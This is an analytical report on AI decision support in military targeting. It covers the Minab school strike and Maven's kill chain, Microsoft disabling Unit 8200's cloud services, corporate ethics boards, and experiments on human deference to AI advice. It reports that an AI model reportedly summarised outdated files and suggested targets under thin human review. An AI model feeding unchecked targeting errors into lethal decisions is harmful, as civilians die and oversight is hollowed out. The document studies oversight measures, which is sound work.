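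Reported death tolls differ, although most come from Iranian officials. Amnesty gives 156 deaths, including 120 children, but could not check the number because Iran had shut down the internet. An earlier version from Amnesty International (2026) gave 168. Human Rights Watch cites at least 175, a figure Iranian authorities gave the New York Times. Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report of at least 165. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

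Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both concluded that the United States broke the laws of war by failing to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Common Dreams reported that Human Rights Watch found no sign of military use of the school, though its researchers had not reached witnesses. Amnesty also faulted Iran for putting a school next to a military base. Neither organisation had access to American targeting files, but their legal conclusion does not depend on what AI did, because an attacker must verify a target whether an analyst or a computer suggested it.

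### The Pentagon's unreleased inquiry

By 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, the New York Times reported. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, whose findings reached Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay was due to the need to look further, since the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. But the Pentagon also put off a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

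In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A Senate committee had already approved a bill limiting Hegseth's travel funds until he releases them, according to Amnesty International USA. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Almost everything the public has heard about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from anonymous officials or people outside the investigation.

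### From sensor data to an approved target

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's main functions at a Palantir conference in March. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports his account and adds some detail. The sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
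2. The software suggests possible targets. Users can ask for a list by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance.
3. For a given target, Maven identifies the unit best placed to attack it and proposes a route and munitions.
4. A commander chooses the target and an attack plan by clicking on a screen.
5. After the attack, the system reviews damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

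Accounts of Claude's role in this sequence conflict. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Claude has a modest role, scanning and summarising documents for Maven to use. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. The Decoder, by contrast, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Loose wording may explain some of the conflict, since a summary that describes a building as a headquarters can put it on a target list without the model having "created" a target. The government has also acknowledged in court that another language model, xAI's Grok, supported strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

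Former military officials told Albergotti that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners select in advance. Analysts would have put it on a list that the military had compiled over decades, and military lawyers would have examined the list. In the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, reviewers would have looked at the target again. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but nobody has said publicly whether they did.

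By this account, the human decision consisted of several decisions made years apart. An analyst classified the building, others kept or failed to correct that classification, and a commander approved the attack. The commander had the final say but probably knew the least about the building, and would have relied on the earlier work being right.

### Reported causes and what the evidence supports

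| Reported cause | Public evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | Press accounts of the preliminary inquiry; satellite images from 2016 onwards | Why nobody corrected the record in almost ten years |
| Ignored warnings | Press accounts of an analyst's note from 2019 | Who, if anyone, read the note |
| Over-reliance on AI | Officials' descriptions of the unreleased inquiry, which earlier official accounts contradict | What Maven displayed, and how long reviewers spent on it |

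There is strong evidence that the intelligence was outdated. Officers are supposed to check older Defense Intelligence Agency data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, and newer imagery would have shown the walls and the playground. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even Iranian business listings included the school.

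The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019 but that the note never reached the people choosing targets, because the military's systems did not exchange data. If so, "ignored" may be the wrong word for the warnings, since nobody weighed this one and rejected it.

The evidence on AI is weaker and has shifted. In March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had identified a chain of failures. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises these as old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates AI's role, since the article lists it as one contributing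 factor, alongside cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir has an interest in saying so, but nobody outside the government can test the claim while the Pentagon withholds the findings.

The March and September accounts could both be right. A person's failure to update a record is human error, and it can lead to a separate failure, in which a reviewer trusts whatever the screen shows. Judging Maven depends on whether officers using older tools and the same record would have caught the mistake, and they might well not have. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls an American strike in 2015, before Project Maven existed, that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in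 Afghanistan. Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been less likely than people to make this error, because it can compare far more images and documents. That may be true of a system told to look for schools, but one that takes its facts from the same uncorrected database would repeat the mistake.

Speed is the best reason to suspect that AI made matters worse. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. However, the averages do not show how long anyone spent on Minab, because large staffs work in parallel and had prepared many targets before the war. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no good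 evidence that Maven has reduced harm or improved accuracy. Pentagon data from 2024 indicated that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Those figures are old, and they measure object recognition, which is a different task from noticing that a known building has a new purpose.

### Amodei's two statements

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". He said that Anthropic had no access to the system and did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. He said the principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had obeyed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he could not know this if he did not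 know what Claude had done.

The objection is fair, but Amodei's inference was reasonable. Everything public about American procedure suggests that an officer approved the strike, and an officer's approval was enough to satisfy Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons. The restriction on surveillance was not at issue. He could therefore be fairly confident that nobody had breached either restriction, whatever Claude had contributed.

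His lack of knowledge fits the court record, which established that Anthropic could not see prompts on the Pentagon's networks. More than three months after the strike, the head of the company knew no more about Claude's role than the press had reported. Outside monitors are no better informed. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), an entry in an incident database, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. It classes the strike as an AI incident but describes Claude's exact use as uncertain.

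The second statement is more troubling for voluntary limits, because better monitoring would not have changed it. Suppose investigators found that Claude had read the old file, described the school as a naval headquarters and ranked it highly, and that an officer had approved it after a few seconds. None of this would have broken Anthropic's restrictions, and OpenAI's clause on independently directing autonomous weapons would not apply. Google's later contract comes closest to covering such a case, since its vague clause on "appropriate" human oversight mentions target selection.

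### What a commitment on decision support would need

To cover such cases, a commitment would have to regulate how people use the software, because a ban on removing people from targeting decisions would not apply. Four terms would address the known and possible failures at Minab.

*Incident reporting* would require the military to tell someone outside the chain of command whenever a strike may have killed civilians and an AI system handled the target. The report should name the model and version and describe what it produced. It should not go only to the supplier, which would have a reason to blame a bad strike on the military's data. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of products they profit from.

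Logs would make those reports reliable. For each target, the system would have to keep the source documents and their dates, the model's prompts and outputs, and a record of who opened the file and for how long. Investigators could then tell whether a language model had been used on the Minab file at all. They could not tell from a log whether a reviewer was thinking, but a pattern of approvals within seconds would be hard to reconcile with careful review.

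A rule setting a *minimum review time* is harder to write. A crew facing a missile launcher that is about to move can't wait an hour, and a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. The rule makes more sense for targets that planners choose in advance. The compound at Minab had probably been on a list for years, so planners could easily have waited another hour. A cap on how many targets one person may approve in a shift might work better than a minimum time.

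*Data-freshness checks* fit the known facts best. The software would show when someone last verified how a site was used. If that record was too old, the software would hold back the target until a person had compared the record with recent imagery and public maps. A date alone would not be enough, because an analyst could renew the record without checking whether the site had changed.

No single developer could fulfil all four terms. Anthropic or OpenAI could require its model to cite the date of every document it summarises, but Palantir controls the screen where officers approve targets, and the military controls the underlying database. A commitment by a model developer alone would leave out the terms most relevant to Minab.

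The military's first objection would be secrecy. Logs reveal what the United States knows and how it found out, and an enemy who learned the review rules could exploit them. This is a strong argument against publishing the logs or giving them to a company, but a much weaker one against keeping them inside the government for review by an inspector general or the congressional committees that already handle classified material. Those committees would still need the power to obtain the logs, and the dispute over the Minab findings suggests they may not have it in practice.

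The other objection is that the commander answers for the attack, and a supplier's timer that delayed a lawful strike could get soldiers killed. Hegseth rejected much milder limits as an attempt at a veto. A developer that added such a block without the Pentagon's agreement would also risk exclusion, because the D.C. Circuit defined manipulating a product broadly. An override would address much of these concerns if the commander had to record a reason for using it. The freshness check would add little to the commander's legal burden, since commanders already have a duty to verify targets.

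The Pentagon could also order these features itself, without a commitment from any developer. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent it, "so they don’t get them". *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians, which suggests it may now be willing to sell such tools.

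## Microsoft and the Israeli military's surveillance of Palestinians

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using, seven weeks after journalists reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Leaked documents had given outsiders enough detail to force a decision, whereas outsiders still cannot tell what AI contributed to the later Minab strike. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, a set of extracts from their reporting for the Guardian, called Microsoft's decision the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

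### What the journalists reported

Unit 8200 is roughly the Israeli army's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Engineers from both sides then built the unit a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Until then, the unit had room to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions of people, and several sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour".

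The journalists had a cache of internal Microsoft documents and had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data belonged to other army units. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites a later Guardian figure of up to 8,000 terabytes for the surveillance data.

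The claims about how the army used the recordings come only from anonymous sources. Three intelligence sources said the army had used the archive to help plan air strikes in Gaza. Several said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks, and one said officers searched it for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source doubted that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were unaware of it, saying it was easy to work out because they had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files.

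### Two reviews

Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli military's use of its technology once. On 15 May 2025, the company acknowledged its wartime sales to the military, nearly three months after an Associated Press (AP) investigation into them, according to an AP report carried by Fortune. In its statement that day, Microsoft (2025) said it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, and that they had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. It said they had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

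The recordings were on Microsoft's own servers, so those blind spots do not explain why the review missed them. Microsoft did not look there because it had promised its customers not to read their content. It also seems to have trusted the wrong people. Arab News, citing the Guardian, reported that the review's conclusion was understood to rest on assurances from staff in Israel, and that senior executives in the United States had begun to doubt what those staff had told them.

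On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers studied Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages. Microsoft says that neither it nor the firm opened any of the ministry's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

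A developer can therefore check a customer's conduct to some extent without reading the customer's data. But Microsoft presumably had most of the same records in May. In August it gained a precise allegation, so the reviewers knew which unit, which country's servers and which kind of file to ask about.

The evidence was also circumstantial. Microsoft has never said publicly that it found recorded calls. Investors who later criticised the company wrote that it had confirmed the storage of mass surveillance data, which goes further than Microsoft's own statements.

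### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft disabled some subscriptions belonging to one unit of Israel's defense ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. It did not list the services or name the unit, which the Guardian's sources identified as Unit 8200. The company relied on its standard terms of service, which forbid any customer to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. This term is broader than the surveillance restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended against the Pentagon, because those protect only Americans.

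Most of the relationship continued. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation, and helps protect Israel's networks. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper*, an October 2026 filing by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, counted at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the army from moving the surveillance to another of its subscriptions. A spokesperson for No Azure for Apartheid, the employees' protest group, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services".

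Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by then. Davies and Abraham reported that the unit appeared to have transferred them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment, and nobody has shown publicly that the data arrived there. Microsoft's 2026 summary mentions the plan but cites only press reports. Military officials told Fabian, in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, that the unit had backed everything up in advance and lost nothing. Officials would want to play down the damage, but the unit had seven weeks' warning, which was ample time to back up the data. There is no sign that the surveillance stopped after Microsoft ended its own part in it.

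### Who brought the decision about

Journalists did the most to bring about Microsoft's decision. In the message announcing it, Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company "could not access". The earlier AP investigation had also led Microsoft to speak publicly, but it produced no allegation that Microsoft could confirm from its own records.

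Microsoft employees had raised concerns since 2024, and one of them interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference in May 2025. Microsoft gave employees' concerns as a reason for its first review, so the protests helped to bring about that review, which found nothing. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that in August protesters set up an encampment at the company's headquarters and occupied Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed four workers who had taken part in protests. People inside the company who talked to reporters or leaked documents achieved more than the protests did, though it is not publicly known whether any of them had also protested. At Google, by contrast, open protest in 2018 was enough to make the company decide not to renew its Project Maven contract.

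Human rights groups had less visible influence on the September decision. A joint letter to Microsoft from Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Access Now, published in Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), came out in October, after the company had acted. A rough comparison is the letters that the digital rights group EFF sent to Google and Amazon from late 2024 about Project Nimbus, their cloud contract with Israel. Amazon ignored them, and Google repeatedly promised answers but took no meaningful action. The cases differ in other ways, including their contract terms, but letters seem to achieve little without a documented breach.

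Shareholders were pressing Microsoft before the scandal broke. *Risky Business*, an investor briefing, says that 59 of them, with more than $80 million in shares, filed a proposal on 1 July 2025, five weeks before the Guardian's article. They ensured that Microsoft would have to defend its checks at its annual meeting that December, though they could not have discovered the recordings. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, from the Quaker organisation AFSC, credits all of these groups with building pressure and the journalists with prompting the decision, which fits the dates.

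### The shareholder votes

Under the proposal, the board would report on how well Microsoft's human rights due diligence (its checks to find and prevent harm to people from its business) works. The report would cover customers who misuse Microsoft's AI or cloud services to violate human rights or international humanitarian law. The board opposed the proposal, describing its existing programme as "longstanding" and "robust", according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025).

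GeekWire reports that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, recommended voting for the proposal, a rare endorsement for a proposal filed for the first time. Its rival Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), campaigned against the proposal, and ADL (2025) said it targeted Israel and was aligned with the movement to boycott the country. The proposal's text applies to every customer, though its supporters' main example was Israel.

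| Proposal | Date of vote | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: report on human rights due diligence | 5 December 2025 | 26.34% |
| Microsoft: report on data operations in "human rights hotspots" | 5 December 2025 | 27.48% |
| Palantir: human rights impact assessment | 2026 | 56% of non-insider investors, according to a filer |
| Microsoft: report on human rights due diligence, refiled | 8 December 2026 | Vote still to come |

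The Microsoft percentages come from the company's official results and exclude abstentions. Both proposals failed, but no other outside proposal at the meeting reached 14%. Microsoft is worth trillions of dollars and the filers owned only a tiny fraction of it, so nearly all the support came from investors who had not signed the proposal.

The prospect of the vote may have influenced Microsoft. A month before the vote, the company told shareholders in its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025) about extra due diligence steps and a new portal where employees can report concerns about how customers use its technology. Microsoft might have made these changes anyway, since Smith had promised in September to apply the lessons of the review. Employees can use the portal anonymously, but they may hesitate after the dismissals.

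The lead filer in the second attempt is a congregation of Catholic sisters, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, Eastern American Area. The congregation and 55 other shareholders together hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, almost four times the previous year's total. Some members of the Jewish Investor Network are co-filers, so Jewish organisations are on both sides of the argument.

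Another co-filer, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, had also filed the Palantir proposal. The 56% figure comes from one of the sisters, quoted by Investor Advocates for Social Justice. It excludes shares held by insiders, so it measures support among outside investors and does not mean the proposal passed.

Shareholder proposals may soon be harder to use as a form of scrutiny. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is moving to end federal oversight of such proposals. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, but other developers may not do the same.

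### Microsoft's final summary

Microsoft closed the inquiry with its June 2026 summary, which reports that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. It promises work in five areas:

- stricter review of national security deals before signing
- closer control of employees' security clearances outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies as circumstances change
- more guidance for staff on acceptable use
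- better ways for staff to raise concerns

The second item may be the most revealing, because an employee with clearance from a foreign military might be forbidden to tell headquarters what the customer is doing. That could explain why the first review relied on poor information, though Microsoft does not say that this happened. In May, there were reports that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli business, but EFF complained that outsiders had to infer any connection with the investigation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that the summary does not mention the departures.

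The summary also does not address whether the recordings helped officers choose targets. Microsoft could hardly have answered that from invoices and emails. The investors also object, with good reason, that the five steps have no deadlines.

A regulator may have more success. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission about the storage of the calls (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*). The Commission oversees Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. +972 Magazine described a 2022 opinion in which Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

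### Would it work elsewhere?

Microsoft could stop the services itself because they ran in its own cloud, whereas Anthropic had no such power over Claude on the Pentagon's networks. OpenAI's cloud-only deployment might put it closer to Microsoft's position, if its staff can actually block requests.

The breach was also unusually clear-cut. Storing a whole population's calls is mass surveillance by almost any definition, whereas storing a disputed target list on the same servers might not break an obvious rule. The public saw the evidence only because insiders leaked it. On a classified network, fewer people know what a customer is doing, and they risk prosecution if they talk.

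The customer's nationality also mattered. Israel could move its data, but it had no evident way to punish Microsoft as the Pentagon punished Anthropic. A better test of whether Microsoft enforces its terms would be a case involving its own government. IPJC, a Catholic social justice centre that published the text of the new proposal, cites reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US immigration police, uses Microsoft's cloud in its crackdown on migrants (IPJC, 2026). Employees have filed internal ethics reports about this use. Microsoft says it does "not believe" that the agency uses the cloud for mass surveillance. The agency is not a military customer, but the same term of service applies.

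Berger (2025) argues in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that companies have a special responsibility here because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. But Berger also asks where that responsibility would end, since an intelligence unit might do similar work in Excel. Berger warns that agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if companies cut them off more often.

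Governments could also use their contracts to prevent suppliers from restricting service, as Israel appears to have done with Project Nimbus. Leaked documents described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* indicate that Google and Amazon are not allowed to impose sanctions like Microsoft's, even if their own policies change.

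## Ethicists as advisers to developers and as critics

Ethicists argue about which uses a developer should refuse and why. They seldom uncover the kind of facts that journalists gave Microsoft, which it needed to enforce its own terms of service. Sometimes they advise the company, but more often they criticize it in print. Google and Axon, a supplier of police equipment, each gave outside ethicists a formal role, and both arrangements ended badly.

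### Ethics boards at Google and Axon

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, nine months after it published its AI Principles. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They were to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under the principles, and Google planned to publish a summary. The announcement did not give the council power to stop a project or require Google to respond to its advice.

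The subjects for Google's AI ethics council included whether the company should work on military AI, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, but a dispute over the council's membership came first. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, Common Dreams (2019) reported. They objected to her statements about transgender people. MIT Technology Review also described Dyan Gibbens, whose company develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, as a contentious member. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

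Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an AI Ethics Board for about four years. Its twelve members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. They could only advise, but they saw products while Axon was still planning them, and the board's operating principles required the company to consult them. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting a tool for collecting social media data withdrawn.

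In the spring of 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, days after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by surveillance cameras. The board had never considered that use, and its chair had begged Smith not to announce it without consulting the board. Nine members resigned on 6 June.

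Axon paused the project, but The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the company later bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, and still described armed robots as a long-term opportunity. An Axon executive leads the council that replaced the board, and the council had published no reports on its website. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that scan for the faces of about 7,000 people on a watch list, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). The trial ended the board's best-known achievement after six years. The board's former chair, Barry Friedman, told the Associated Press that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or testing, while Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", the Daily Herald reported.

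Google's council failed because the company chose members its own staff would not accept. Axon's board worked until the chief executive wanted something it opposed. This failure is more worrying because better appointments would not have prevented it. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

Some developers take ethical advice from their own staff. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, so its reviewers appear to have had some influence over defence work. It is unclear whether any of them were ethicists, or whether they could have blocked the bid on their own. At OpenAI, Shoker was often asked for "feedback" on military usage policies, which is a weak mandate. She left thinking no leading developer had a coherent policy.

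Other ethicists work with armed forces. Military ethicists at the University of New South Wales in Canberra study how AI affects decisions to shoot, and some teach trainee officers at Australia's defence academy. They can influence the people who will use these systems, whereas a developer's adviser is limited to the product and its terms.

### Do two restrictions set the bar too low?

In *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, Dorsey, Schwarz and three other academics praised Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's demand but argued that the dispute set the ethical bar "problematically low". Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions covers decision support, which is where they think the moral damage starts. Their argument is about moral agency, a person's capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to take responsibility for it. An officer can hold back from an attack only after noticing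 a reason to do so. If software selects the facts that reach the officer, and everyone treats it as the expert, the officer gradually loses both the ability and the willingness to object, so the officer's approval of each strike means less.

Dorsey and colleagues expect language models to make this worse, and conclude that they should probably be "nowhere near a targeting decision loop" for the foreseeable future. They also think Anthropic overlooks the deeper problem when it appeals to unreliability, because greater accuracy would not restore the officer's agency and might reduce it further by giving the officer more reason to stop checking.

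The most serious reply is that nobody has shown officers behave this way. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. They overlook the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine's advice, especially when much is at stake. Researchers have found evidence of both tendencies.

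### Experiments on deference to machine advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that participants deferred strongly to a robot's advice. Participants saw eight images in turn for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each person did this twelve times and never learned which answers were right.

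| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than chance after the robot disagreed, because they were usually right at first and so the robot's random disagreement was usually wrong. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they still rated it as better at the task than themselves. However, the participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures.

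In the West Point experiment on identifying aircraft, cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues estimated the chance of following it at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is less convincing because the number of trials suggests it includes people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it.

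The largest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), describes a detailed replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. The participants showed algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, apparently describing the same research, says participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information removed the difference.

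This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a colleague's, but it does not show that they examined either carefully enough. A participant could approve too many strikes from both sources and still appear averse to algorithms. Study participants may also take more care than a tired officer working through a long list of targets. And if explanations make soldiers more willing to approve a machine's targets, a plausible explanation for a wrong target could increase harm.

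In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a team in Australia (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled the objects on screen. The labels had almost no effect in either direction, and no significant effect in simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes. The Australian Army Research Centre points out that most researchers assume people will give such data at least some weight, and that this assumption may be wrong.

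Moral judgements seem easier to change. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then used a five-point scale to show how they would trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 49% of those with a robot changed their answer, as did 48% of those with a human. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the assistant gave the opposite advice. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again. If the result holds, the robot was no more persuasive than the human. But one model, unlike a human adviser, can give the same slanted advice to thousands of officers.

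The study closest to Dorsey and colleagues' concern is *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), in which cadets played drone operators with support from an aggressive AI, a cautious AI or no AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and cadets said they felt less responsible when either AI was involved. However, an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in the difficult cases, so even this study gives mixed evidence for a loss of agency.

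The experiments suggest that deference depends on what people can check. It was strongest when they had only a fading memory to rely on, and weak or absent when they could see the evidence. The prospect of killing civilians also made people more careful. The Israeli participants became more wary as expected civilian harm rose, and Holbrook's were less willing to abandon a judgement that a target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a study outside the military, raises another concern, because for an officer, saying "I don't know" often means holding fire.

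These results support limiting language models in targeting work, but not banning them from it. The limit would apply where the officer sees only the machine's summary and has no independent way to check it, as may have happened before the Minab strike. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions covers that case, so Dorsey and colleagues are right that the standard is too low, even if they overstate how predictably people defer to machines.

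Shereshevsky has another reason for thinking so that doesn't depend on deference, developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies used to leave many of these targets alone, partly because they could not find them. Suppose human analysts identify a hundred lawful targets in a year and software identifies fifty a day. Officers could check every one properly, approve them all and cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

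One remedy he suggests is to presume that a strike prepared with such software is unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He concedes that this could tempt the defending side to hide among civilians. He also accepts that the argument is theoretical, since armies deeply hostile to each other might destroy as much without the software. Still, he identifies a drawback of decision support that would remain even if every model were accurate and every officer attentive.

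### How far "lawful" can stretch

Shoker objects to "all lawful purposes" because governments reinterpret the law. She gives two American examples. Under President George W. Bush, government lawyers wrote the "torture memos", which approved brutal interrogation methods. The Obama administration systematically left certain civilians out of its count of people killed by drone strikes. Congress did not have to change a statute first in either case.

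The second example matters particularly for AI because a system that estimates civilian harm depends on someone's definition of a civilian. If officials narrow the definition, the system will report less expected harm from the same strike, and the strike may pass a legal test it would otherwise have failed. Dorsey and colleagues also point out that one of the governments that launched the American and Israeli attack on Iran, which they consider illegal, decides what counts as lawful use under the contracts.

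A defender of the clause can reply that company policies are at least as easy to loosen. OpenAI could drop its ban on military use without anyone else's consent, but government lawyers can be overruled by courts, Congress or their successors. The Justice Department, for example, withdrew its most notorious torture memo in 2004.

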